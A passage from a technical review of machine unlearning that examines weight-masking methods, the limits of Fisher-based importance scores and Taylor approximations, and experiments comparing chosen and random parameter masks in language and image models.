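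If a weight matters only for an ability the retain set doesn't cover, the sign of its retain gradient is close to arbitrary. Like the importance scores, the rule ignores interactions between weights and is reliable only for small steps.

Later training often restores the knowledge that an unlearning method seemed to have removed. Sondej and colleagues therefore measured forgetting after a fixed amount of retraining on the forget set. Their method, MUDMAN, combines disruption masking with two other techniques. They tested it on three models with 14 million to about a billion parameters, using tasks that included forgetting how to write Python and forgetting hazardous biology. MUDMAN outperformed an earlier method, TAR, by 40%, and the mask accounted for most of the improvement.

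Sondej and Yang later found that such masks don't prevent all the damage. In the capitals test, they used the update for Italy to predict which weights would harm other facts, then checked the effect on Spain. Masking individual weights reduced the damage, but the harmful weights for Italy and Spain didn't match exactly. The damage followed the rows and columns of each weight matrix, because an update multiplies the signals entering a layer by the gradients coming back to it. Masking whole rows and columns lowered the ratio of damage to wanted forgetting from 33% to 5%. They still found this too coarse, so their final method instead filters those signals to remove patterns common to many texts before calculating the update.

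### Abilities outside the retain set

All of these papers include tests beyond the retain set, some far more thorough than others. Cai and colleagues tested knowledge of real authors and world facts, and found that both plain subtraction and the rescaled edits preserved it well. The model mainly lost knowledge of the retained fictional authors, whom it had learned about in the same brief fine-tuning as the authors it was meant to forget.

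Agarwal and colleagues also tested world facts on TOFU, and their OLMo-1B results show that accuracy on the retain set can hide large losses elsewhere. The model answered 48.71% of the world-fact questions correctly before unlearning. After unlearning with an ordinary optimiser and no mask, it still answered 63.00% of the retain questions, but only 0.85% of the world-fact questions. With SIMU, it answered 42.74% of the world-fact questions, a loss of six points. On Llama-2-7B, world-fact accuracy fell from 86.32% to 82.90% with SIMU and to 82.05% without the mask. The published percentages fit a test of 117 questions, so the model answered only one more question correctly with SIMU than without the mask.

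Wuerkaixi and colleagues built a broader test, TRAVIS, from text on many topics that the models generated and probably saw in training. Unlearning three Harry Potter books with ALKN lowered Llama-2-7B's TRAVIS score from 0.764 to 0.562. WAGLE lowered it to 0.459, even though the model forgot less of the books. Two other methods lowered it to zero.

To limit the damage to performance on general text, Sondej and Yang stopped unlearning once the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. Under that limit, two established methods lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by at most one percentage point, so the researchers allowed those methods 30 times as much damage in the main comparison.

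For the hazardous-biology task, MUDMAN's developers rejected any run that lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They excluded its questions on biology and health, which keeps the intended forgetting from counting as damage but leaves harmless medical and biological knowledge untested. In the Wikipedia experiment, Wybitul and colleagues found more damage to knowledge of subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, than to knowledge of other subjects.

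## Why do importance scores fail to predict side effects?

An importance score describes one weight at a time, close to its current value, averaged over some set of examples, so it can miss damage that depends on how the changed weights work together, how far they move, and what people later use the model for. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a function near a known point, shows what the score leaves out.

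If an edit changes each weight θ_i by δ_i, the average loss on the retain set changes by

sum over i of g_i δ_i + ½ × sum over i and j of h_ij δ_i δ_j + higher terms

Here g_i and h_ii are the slope and curvature of the retain-set loss for weight i. For two different weights, h_ij measures how much moving weight j changes the slope for weight i. The h_ij form the Hessian matrix H, so papers usually write the middle term as ½δᵀHδ. For models with a bowl-shaped loss, *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) estimates the change in retain loss from the first two terms and neglects the rest.

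Optimal Brain Damage, the pruning method from 1989, keeps only the h_ii. Foster and colleagues justify their score in a similar way, stating that the diagonal Fisher information is equivalent to the second derivative of the loss. With a Fisher score F_i in place of each h_ii, the estimate becomes

½ × sum over i of F_i δ_i²

This leaves out the gradient, every interaction between two different weights, and the higher terms.

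### Weights that act together

Suppose an edit deletes two weights that each have a value of 1 and a curvature of 1, and the gradient is zero. Each δ is −1, so the diagonal estimate is ½(1 + 1) = 1.0. The interaction adds h₁₂ × (−1) × (−1) = h₁₂.

| Interaction h₁₂ | Loss from deleting one weight | Diagonal estimate for deleting both | Quadratic loss from deleting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
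| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The scores are identical in all three rows, but the damage differs by a factor of 19. With an interaction of +0.9, the two weights usually push the output in the same direction, so deleting both removes two contributions that add up. With −0.9, their contributions mostly cancel, so deleting both hardly changes the output.

The full matrix could also be used to limit the damage. If an edit deletes only the first weight and h₁₂ is +0.9, raising the second weight from 1 to 1.9 reduces the added loss from 0.5 to 0.095. Hassibi and Stork built this correction into their pruning method and found that every Hessian they examined was far from diagonal. They tested the method on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The diagonal rule deleted a weight the network needed, and further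 training could not bring the error back to zero. Using the full matrix, they deleted a different weight, adjusted the others and kept the error at zero.

Those networks were tiny, and the problem may be milder in large ones. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) cites research finding that off-diagonal Fisher entries, which represent interactions between weights, are usually about √n times smaller than diagonal ones, where n is the number of weights. In a ResNet18 with 11 million weights, they would typically be about 3,300 times smaller.

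But any two changed weights can interact, and there are many such pairs. To make ResNet18 forget rockets, Foster and colleagues changed 1.7% of its weights. That is about 187,000 weights, which form about 17 billion pairs. If those weights all had the same curvature and moved equally far, and every interaction raised the loss, the interactions would add about 56 times as much loss as the diagonal terms. If each interaction instead raised or lowered the loss at random, they would almost cancel. We can't safely assume this, because the edit selects weights that all respond strongly to the same forget set.

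*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) argues that the empirical Fisher matrix of Llama-3.1-8B is approximately block-diagonal, with one block for each layer. This would justify ignoring interactions between layers, but not those among the millions of weights within each layer. The paper leaves measuring the neglected entries to a later version.

### The gradient is small but not zero

Pruning methods usually drop the gradient term because training ends near a minimum. At a minimum for the full training data, though, the retain-set gradient only balances the forget-set gradient and need not be zero. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) starts from this balance to work out where retraining would move the weights, if the retrained model lies close by. To a first approximation, the move is

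p/(1 − p) × H_r⁻¹ g_f

where p is the forget set's share of the data, g_f is its gradient and H_r is the Hessian on the retain set. Calculating this direction takes the inverse of the whole matrix. Dampening moves each selected weight towards zero, even if retraining would have made it larger.

Training often stops before reaching a minimum, so *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) keeps the gradient term in its pruning scores. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), a paper on pruning language models, also warns that this term may not be zero in practice.

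### Small-step estimates of large steps

The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that the quadratic estimate assumes the curvature stays the same along the whole path of the edit. At its usual ResNet18 settings, selective synaptic dampening shrinks each selected weight by over 90%, so the assumption has to hold over a long path.

A classifier with a single weight, θ, shows how wrong the estimate can be. Suppose it gives the correct label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−6θ)), and θ is 1. The probability is then 0.9975 and the loss is 0.0025. Based on the gradient and curvature at that point, deleting the weight (setting it to 0) should raise the loss by 0.059. It actually lowers the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.691, nearly 12 times the estimate. The estimate is too low because it is based only on the point where the classifier is confident and the loss is almost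 flat, and the loss gets much steeper as confidence falls.

Laurent and colleagues tested the effect of step size by pruning three image classifiers. When they chose weights by Optimal Brain Damage score and deleted them all at once, with no limit on step size, the result diverged for all five seeds. Dividing the pruning into as many as 140 steps, and recomputing the scores before each, greatly reduced the change in loss. Pruning normally removes a much larger share of a network than dampening changes, so these results don't directly apply to dampening. But dampening also makes its whole edit in one step, without recomputing the scores.

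Adding the next term of the expansion is impractical. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that the number of values involved is the cube of the number of weights, or about 10²¹ for ResNet18. Mathematical bounds on the neglected terms exist, but the paper finds they can be too loose to be useful.

### What a ratio leaves open

Selective synaptic dampening does not even compute the diagonal estimate. If it multiplies a weight by β, that estimate would be

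½ × F_r × θ² × (1 − β)²

where F_r is the weight's score on the retain set. The ratio that the method uses to select weights does not limit F_r, and the weight's size θ plays no part in it. The three made-up weights below all have a forget score 50 times their full-data score, so with α = 10 and λ = 1 the rule multiplies each by 0.02.

| Weight | F_r | Old value | Estimated rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
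| A | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.000005 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| C | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.19 |

The rule treats them identically, although the estimated damage from C is 40,000 times that from A. It also doesn't limit the total damage. The rocket experiment changed 187,000 weights. If each change had added 0.00001 to the loss, together they would have added 1.87. For comparison, guessing at random among 100 classes gives a loss of 4.6.

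### The empirical Fisher and curvature

The estimates so far assume that the Fisher score equals the curvature, which is false for most of the scores in use. The true Fisher weights every label by the probability the model gives it, while the empirical Fisher uses only the label in the data.

In the one-weight classifier, the gradient is −0.0148 for the correct label and 5.985 for the wrong one. The wrong label has a probability of only 0.0025, but its gradient is so large that it accounts for nearly all of the true Fisher, which equals the curvature, 0.0888. The empirical Fisher is 0.0148², or 0.00022, about 400 times too small.

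Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, showed that this is a general problem. The empirical Fisher approaches the true one at a minimum if the model can represent the real label probabilities and is trained on enough data for its size. Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gradients for the true labels shrink towards zero while the curvature remains. A model can be accurate without meeting these conditions. In a set of small examples, the models that violated them were at least 85% accurate, while the one that met them was 73% accurate.

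The error in the importance scores depends on how well the model fits each example, so it does not cancel in selective synaptic dampening's ratio of forget-set to full-data scores, as a constant factor would. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the empirical Fisher weights each example by the square of its output error. If a two-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on one image and 0.60 on another, the output errors are 0.01 and 0.40, and the second image counts 1,600 times as much. A weight that the model needs for thousands of images it recognises confidently can therefore have a low full-data score, and a few poorly fitted forget images may be enough to select it.

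Wiest studied models learning new tasks and found that removing this weighting raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Nobody has shown the same gain for dampening, but dampening uses the same flawed score.

Kunstner and colleagues mainly criticised optimisers that multiply gradients by the inverse of the empirical Fisher. *Forgetting That Sticks* argues that the criticism does not apply to unlearning methods that never invert the matrix. Selective synaptic dampening doesn't invert it, but it does divide by the full-data score, so the ratio rises when that score is too low.

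*Fishers for Free?* (2025) notes that the empirical Fisher remains popular for measuring importance, and Cai and colleagues also use squared gradients on the observed data to derive the Fisher version of their language-model edit. Kunstner and colleagues point out that drawing one label per example from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation. In van de Ven's harder benchmark, the exact calculation on 500 examples took no longer than the batched shortcut, and accuracy was over a point higher.

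### Losses hidden by an average

Even a perfect prediction of the average retain loss could miss serious damage to a small group. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) removed half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, left the other half in the retain set, and compared several unlearning methods with retraining.

| Method | Retain accuracy relative to retraining, all classes (points) | Retain accuracy relative to retraining, couches (points) |
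|---|---|---|
| Influence Unlearning | −0.3 | −25.0 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | −1.3 | −33.1 |
| Random labels | −5.3 | −11.4 |
| SalUn | −5.6 | −18.5 |

Influence Unlearning, which uses curvature to estimate the effect of removing data, looks almost harmless in the first column. The remaining couches make up about 0.5% of the retain set, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point. Dolgova and Stich did not test selective synaptic dampening, but its full-data score is also an average over many examples.

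They also analysed why the damage is concentrated. In a linear model, gradient ascent on one forgotten example harms a retained example in proportion to the square of the overlap between their features. For random labelling, they found that training on the whole retain set can restore performance on the retained examples but leave errors on new inputs that resemble the forget set. A low loss on retained training data is therefore weak evidence that the model still handles new pictures of couches correctly.

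Importance scores don't measure the gradient or curvature of the loss on abilities that the scoring data doesn't exercise. A small edit could damage such an ability even where the retain-set loss is flat. This problem is larger for language models, because their retain sets cover so little of what they can do.

### What the scores can still do

Ranking weights is an easier task than predicting damage. When Le Cun and colleagues deleted weights in order of their scores, the loss rose much less than when they deleted the smallest weights first. Random deletion did so badly that its curve would not fit on the same chart. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights and keep almost the same performance, although their loss predictions had broken down at about 30%. A score can evidently remain useful for choosing weights after it has stopped predicting the total damage. (Whether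 this holds for unlearning requires a comparison with randomly chosen weights, which the next section takes up.)

Foster and colleagues also defend their method on the grounds that it changes few weights. This limits the number of interactions and usually the total size of the edit. But the settings that worked for unlearning the rocket class failed badly for the baby class, so a sparse edit can still be harmful.

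Better curvature estimates would improve predictions of average loss, but the full curvature matrix for ResNet18 would have 121 trillion entries. Once an edit has been made, anyone with retained data can run the edited model on it and measure the change in average loss directly, without the approximation. That change may not predict the final result for methods that repair the model afterwards. In experiments by Laurent and colleagues, the pruning rule that best preserved the loss did not always produce the best network after further training.

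### Checking each small step

Some methods respond to the small-step problem by taking small steps. They compute new gradients before each one and choose a direction that should not raise the retain loss. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, fix the amount Q by which a step must raise the forget loss and the maximum length R of the step, then find the step that is best for the retain set. To a first approximation, some harm is unavoidable when

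g_r · g_f > √(|g_r|² |g_f|² − Q² |g_r|² / R²)

The left side measures how closely the two gradients align. If both gradients have length 1, R is 0.1 and Q is 0.06, the threshold is 0.8. When the alignment is above 0.8, every step no longer than R that achieves the forgetting required by Q must raise the average retain loss. Raising Q to 0.08, which requires more forgetting, lowers the threshold to 0.6. The model's owner can check this condition before making the step, which importance scores don't allow. The condition covers only the average retain loss and ignores curvature.

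In *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*, Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) offer guarantees for a mask. They call an update feasible if the gradients indicate that it raises neither the unlearning loss (which the optimiser minimises to make the model forget) nor the average loss on a chosen constraint set. One way to build such an update is to change only the weights for which the gradients of the two losses have the same sign, much like disruption masking in language models.

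Their basic guarantee is that, for any feasible update, there is a learning rate small enough that one step from the original weights raises neither loss, but the proposition gives no value for that rate. The guarantee applies to the average over the constraint set, which in their main tests is the retained training data. It doesn't cover individual examples, particular classes, test data or other abilities.

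Curvature determines how small the step has to be. If a step of length s lowers the constraint loss at a rate a, and the curvature in that direction is h, the loss changes by about

−a × s + ½ × h × s²

so the step is safe only while s is below 2a/h. On data the model has already learned, a is tiny. Take a forget set that is 1% of the data, a model at an exact minimum, a forget gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 1. Moving in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest is then safe up to a length of 0.02. A step of 0.1 raises the retain loss by about 0.004. If the constraint gradient is exactly zero, any direction that doesn't raise the unlearning loss counts as feasible, but at a curved minimum every step raises the constraint loss. The published proof avoids this case by assuming that both losses strictly fall, which the definition does not require.

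In practice the gradients are noisy because they come from small batches. Dine and colleagues treat each batch gradient as the true gradient plus Gaussian noise, and calculate for each weight the probability that the two true gradients have the same sign. If one measured gradient is 1 standard deviation above zero and the other is 0.5 above, the probability is 63%. The "probably aligned" in the paper's title refers to this probability for a single weight, not to the probability that the edited model will be undamaged. One version of the mask changes weights whose probability exceeds a threshold. The default threshold is 0.3, so the mask also includes weights whose signs are more likely to disagree than agree.

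The other version multiplies each weight's update by its probability. Dine and colleagues prove that, again at a sufficiently small learning rate, neither loss rises on average over random batches, though an individual step may still do harm. The proof assumes that the two batch gradients have an average dot product of zero. They measured values of about 0.00001 or less, but a dot product can be that small because the gradients are short, even if they are not close to perpendicular.

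They tested the masks on VGG16, a convolutional network, by relabelling a random tenth of CIFAR-10. The last column is the accuracy on the forget set minus a retrained network's accuracy on the same set, so zero is ideal.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Forget-set gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.63% | 92.66% | 5.82 |
| Relabelled, no mask | 99.24% | 92.77% | 4.62 |
| Relabelled, matching signs only | 98.76% | 92.18% | 2.30 |
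| Relabelled, weighted by probability | 98.75% | 91.71% | 0.41 |

The probability-weighted version came very close to the retrained network on the forget set. It kept retain accuracy at the original level, in line with the guarantee. Test accuracy, which the guarantee doesn't cover, fell by about one point.

The simple sign mask did much worse on a ResNet18 trained to read house numbers. Adding the mask to a method that directly raises the forget loss reduced retain accuracy from 99.74% to 88.57% and test accuracy from 94.75% to 75.99%. Dine and colleagues attribute the drop to batch noise, which can make two measured gradients agree in sign when the true ones do not. Weighting by probability brought retain accuracy back to 99.56% and test accuracy to 93.42%.

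## Do the chosen parameters matter, or would random ones do?

Every mask is based on the assumption that scores can find the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge, and that changing only those weights will leave everything else intact. But the scores might pick the wrong weights, or they might pick the right ones and changing them might still do as much harm as changing any others.

A test of whether the chosen parameters matter should keep the edit the same and change only which weights it may alter. One copy of the model gets the chosen mask and another gets a random mask of the same size. If the scores used to choose the mask are useful, the chosen mask should produce more forgetting for the same loss of utility. Comparing complete unlearning methods can't settle the question, because they usually differ in their losses and settings as well as their masks.

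### A warning from model editing

Model editing changes what a language model states as fact, for example by making it place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. Researchers often use causal tracing to choose where to edit. They add noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, restore the original internal signals at a few layers, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

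Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then edited each fact at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At the layer normally used for editing, edits worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing had located there.

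The editing method succeeded almost fully at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. The result also held when they measured damage to facts about similar subjects. Causal tracing differs from the gradient scores behind most masks, so the result is a reason for caution about unlearning, but the study didn't test unlearning itself.

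### Random regions in language models

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran that test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Each MLP in these models computes a weighted sum:

MLP output = sum over i of m_i × v_i

The v_i, called value vectors, are rows of a weight matrix, and m_i measures how strongly the current text activates v_i. Lee and colleagues selected whole value vectors, which earlier research suggests are where MLPs store factual knowledge.

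They trained the models on TOFU's fictional authors, then made them unlearn a tenth of that data by changing only 10% of the value vectors. They compared choosing the vectors at random with three selection methods. Activations picks the vectors that respond most strongly to the forget set. MemFlex picks those with large forget-set gradients that don't align too closely with the retain-set gradients. WAGLE scores each vector by its contribution to forgetting minus its interference with retention.

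An edit that forgets more usually does more harm, so a comparison at one arbitrary stopping point can favour either side. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each model until it had nearly forgotten everything in the forget set, then mixed its weights with the original ones:

mixed weights = (1 − t) × original + t × unlearned

Raising t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 traces a curve from no forgetting to nearly complete forgetting. The area under this curve is larger when the model keeps more of the retain set at each level of forgetting. Another measure of forgetting statistically compares the model with the retrained reference at the point where utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Zero is again a perfect match.

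| Value vectors | Area, Llama | Forgetting at 95% utility, Llama | Area, OLMo | Forgetting at 95% utility, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection did best on both measures and both models, although its lead over WAGLE in area on Llama was within the variation between random draws. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rates until each model had nearly forgotten the data, and random vectors needed a rate six times as high as Activations and WAGLE did. The vectors selected by those two scores may therefore have had more influence on the forget set, but they didn't produce a better trade-off.

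WAGLE normally scores individual weights, so the switch to value vectors might have hurt its performance. Lee and colleagues also ran it in its original form, which updates 80% of the weights, and random selection still did better. However, any two masks of that size share at least 60% of the model's weights, so this comparison is weak evidence about which weights matter. When they reduced the share of value vectors to 5% or changed the unlearning loss, WAGLE had a very slightly larger area than random selection but worse forgetting at 95% utility.

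### Writing the knowledge into a known place

The scores might have lost to random selection simply because they failed to find the right vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the forget-set knowledge had gone:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set alone, changing any of its weights. This model is also the retrained reference.
2. They picked 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors.
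3. They unlearned the forget set twice, once by changing only those same vectors and once by changing only a different random 10%.

Unlearning in the true region simulates a scoring rule that makes no mistakes. Of the four losses tested, WGA and NPO make the original answers less likely, DPO trains the model to prefer an answer like "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal signals on forget examples towards a random direction. The table gives the area under the curve, averaged over five seeds.

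| Loss | Llama, true region | Llama, other region | OLMo, true region | OLMo, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Each region had the larger area in four of the eight comparisons. On forgetting at 95% utility, the true region did better in five of eight. None of the 16 differences was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.31). A similar test on LUME's fake personal records also found no significant difference. With so few seeds, the experiments could have missed a small advantage for the true region, but they would probably have detected a large one.

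Lee and colleagues then dropped the unlearning losses and trained each region directly to make every MLP's output match the retrained reference model's. On Llama, the other region reproduced those outputs about as well as the true region did.

This may be partly because the true region was never reserved for the forget set. Its vectors already held knowledge from the original training and the retain set before the model was trained on the forget set, so changing them risks damaging other knowledge, just as changing any other vectors would.

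This setup was artificial because ordinary training changes every weight, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their finding may not hold for models trained that way. They also left out the attention layers.

### LACUNA: measuring where the edits land

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, also wrote knowledge into known weights, but used individual weights and much more training. They used OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and invented 1,200 people with email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks.

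Training then continued on a mixture of ordinary text and text about the invented people. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the 5% of eligible weights assigned to that person's group. With 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise enough to be useful. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set, so the forget-set details went into a known 15% of the eligible weights.

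Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods:

- SimNPO trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely and can change any weight.
- AlphaEdit changes a few early and middle layers, and adjusts its edits to avoid disturbing knowledge that the model should keep.
- MemFlex, in its original form, uses gradients to choose whole modules to update.

They also built an oracle, which is given the true mask and changes only the weights inside it. It raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.

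To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues scored how much each weight changed, or how far the edit reversed what the weight had learned about the invented people. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the true mask scores higher than a random weight from outside it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They used several versions of the score and reported each method's best result.

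The table shows the results for removing email addresses from the 7-billion-parameter model. "Tokens matched" is the share of each answer's tokens that the model still predicts correctly.

| Method | Precision | Forget tokens matched | Retain tokens matched | Probability of retained answers | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | 1.5% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | 0.0% | −1.5 |
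| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | 100% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | 99.9% | −1.5 |

The existing methods' precision never exceeded 0.516 across both models and all four kinds of personal detail. Also counting the retain groups' weights as correct raised the highest precision only to 0.522.

These low scores partly reflect the design. The target weights are scattered at random, so every large module contains about the same share of them, and a method that chooses whole modules can't do much better than chance. Boglioni and colleagues also measured the precision of AlphaEdit and MemFlex within the parts they could edit, and it was no better. They did not test selective synaptic dampening or any other rule that scores individual weights, so LACUNA's results don't establish whether a Fisher score would identify the right ones.

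Precision also doesn't explain the differences in utility among the existing methods. On the larger model, SimNPO lost between 25 and 31 points on MMLU, depending on the kind of detail it removed. AlphaEdit and MemFlex were no more precise, but lost at most 1.5 points. However, MemFlex sharply reduced the probability the model gave to the retained answers, even though the model still ranked every token of those answers first. Neither MMLU nor the share of tokens matched would have shown this damage.

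The oracle forgot the addresses, kept the retained answers at nearly full probability and lost little on MMLU. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that accurate localisation makes unlearning much easier, but the experiment doesn't establish this because the oracle also used a different loss from SimNPO and, on this model, half the learning rate. Restricting an edit to any 15% of the weights might also limit the damage. Separating these explanations would require running the oracle's loss on a random mask of the same size. Lee and colleagues ran a similar control with value vectors and found no clear advantage for the true region.

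LACUNA did find one possible benefit that Lee and colleagues didn't test for. Boglioni and colleagues trained the models on other people's details after unlearning, then checked whether the forgotten details came back. Fewer email addresses returned after the oracle's edit than after any other method's. For phone and licence numbers, though, SimNPO was as effective as the oracle at preventing their return.

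### Image models

Results for image classifiers give more support for choosing weights. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, unlearned half the images of two CIFAR-10 classes from a ResNet18. They reinitialised the selected weights, then trained those weights and the final layer on the retain set.

Rules that didn't use the forget set did badly. Resetting the layers nearest the output preserved test accuracy, but the network didn't forget enough unless the rule reset nearly all of it. Resetting the layers nearest the input made the network forget, but at many mask sizes it also lowered test accuracy more.

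Torkzadehmahani and colleagues did better with a score based on the forget set. They multiply each weight by its forget-set gradient, average the largest results within each channel (a group of weights that produces one feature), and select whole channels. They compared this score and two others with random masks that selected the same number of weights or channels in each layer, about 16% of the network in total. Both gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a gap of zero means the result matches the retrained network.

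| Score | Forget accuracy too high, chosen | Forget accuracy too high, random | Test accuracy too low, chosen | Test accuracy too low, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CritMem | 13.25 | 18.60 | 2.85 | 1.99 |
| SalUn's score | 8.26 | 13.26 | 3.50 | 1.91 |
| New score | 2.86 | 8.58 | 2.62 | 1.89 |

(CritMem resets one channel at a time until the network gets a forget image wrong.)

The chosen masks came five to six points closer to the right amount of forgetting, and the researchers conclude that the method works because it finds the critical weights. But the random masks did slightly less damage to test accuracy with all three scores. They also produced less forgetting, so the two kinds of mask might only represent different points on the same trade-off between forgetting and accuracy. A curve like the one Lee and colleagues drew would help settle this.

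The benefit of scoring the channels on the forget set also depended on which images it contained. When the forget set was a random tenth of the training images, scoring on the whole training set worked nearly as well. This makes sense because a random sample has much the same gradients as the rest of the data.

Habbati and colleagues also worked with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 but found no advantage in choosing the weights. They removed one class at a time using SalUn's training procedure with either SalUn's mask, a random mask of the same size, a Fisher mask or no mask. Every version stopped recognising the class. They then averaged the network's internal features over five pictures of the forgotten class and tried to identify other pictures of it by their closeness to that average. They identified 93.2% to 93.9% of these pictures with all four versions, compared with 41.5% with a retrained network.

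Habbati and colleagues set a margin of five points in advance and showed that the differences fell within it. This is a stronger test of sameness than failing to find a significant difference. But their test measures what remains of the forgotten class, so it doesn't show whether the masks have different side effects.

They also argue that SalUn's masks are hardly specific to the class being removed, but their measurements don't support this. Masks for two different classes shared about 57% of their weights, compared with the 50% that random masks would share. If SalUn picked the same weights for every class, the masks would share close to 100%.

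More convincingly, they froze the late layers, where the gradients are largest, and let only the early part of the network change, which holds about a quarter of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the retained classes matched the retrained network's.

### The choice matters more for some edits than others

The two ResNet18 studies disagree, so the difference between image and language models doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. The type of edit probably matters more. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used an experiment on truthfulness to show how much difference the type of edit can make. They took a language model whose attention layers contain 1,024 units, called heads, and chose the 16 whose activity best distinguished true answers from false ones.

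The first experiment used a fixed edit, which adds a precomputed signal to each selected head. The chosen heads did far better than random ones, and editing many of the random heads had no noticeable effect. The next experiment used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. The same random heads then often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning without restricting the heads. Of 24 heads picked at random and edited alone, five worked as well as the unrestricted fine-tuning.

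Training can adapt to whatever weights it is given, because it works out a direction and a distance for each one. Selective synaptic dampening only moves each selected weight towards zero, so its ability to remove one thing and spare another has to come from the choice of weights. Random selection should therefore do much worse with dampening than with the trained edits that Lee and colleagues studied, just as random deletion did much worse than scored deletion in pruning. This is a prediction, because none of these studies compared dampening on chosen and random weights.

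The image experiments fit this explanation only partly, since both used training. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues first reset weights, then trained the network on retained data alone. Only the reset pushed the network to forget, so it mattered which weights they reset. Habbati and colleagues trained the network on wrong labels, which pushed it to forget regardless of which weights it could change.

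The choice of which layers to edit can also matter even if the knowledge isn't stored there. Hase and colleagues found that some layers were much better to edit than others, but causal tracing didn't identify them. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, therefore combines causal tracing with tests that transplant weights and measure interference. It found that the layers selected this way were important for selectively removing a person's identity when only the forget set was available.

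### A tie doesn't mean that knowledge is spread evenly

In a controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues wrote the forget-set knowledge into a known 10% of the value vectors, and editing a different 10% worked about as well as editing those. So even if random weights work as well as chosen ones, that doesn't show that the model spreads each piece of knowledge evenly across its weights.

This is possible because an edit can cancel knowledge without changing the weights that hold it. Suppose one value vector adds 5 to the score of the answer "Paris" and another adds nothing. An editor can remove the 5 by setting the first vector's contribution to zero or by changing the second to contribute −5. The score is the same either way, although all of the knowledge was in the first vector. Similarly, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers in GPT-J could store a given fact and only some happen to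 do so.

The two edits could still have different consequences. The second leaves the original knowledge in place, so later training that weakens the cancelling vector could bring the answer back. That might explain why fewer email addresses returned after the oracle's edit in LACUNA. The two vectors may also respond to different prompts, in which case each edit would change different other answers. Knowing where the knowledge is stored would not be enough to predict which ones.

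## How much does the damage vary between models, settings and requests?

When Foster and colleagues used selective synaptic dampening to make ResNet18 forget the CIFAR-100 class "baby", its retain accuracy fell to 44.05%, with a published standard deviation of 0.00. The deviation is zero because each run edited the same trained network, and the method should give the same result whenever it starts from the same weights. It doesn't show that every ResNet18 would lose the same amount. Someone about to edit a different network needs to know how much results vary between networks, settings and deletion requests.

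### Networks that differ only in their seed

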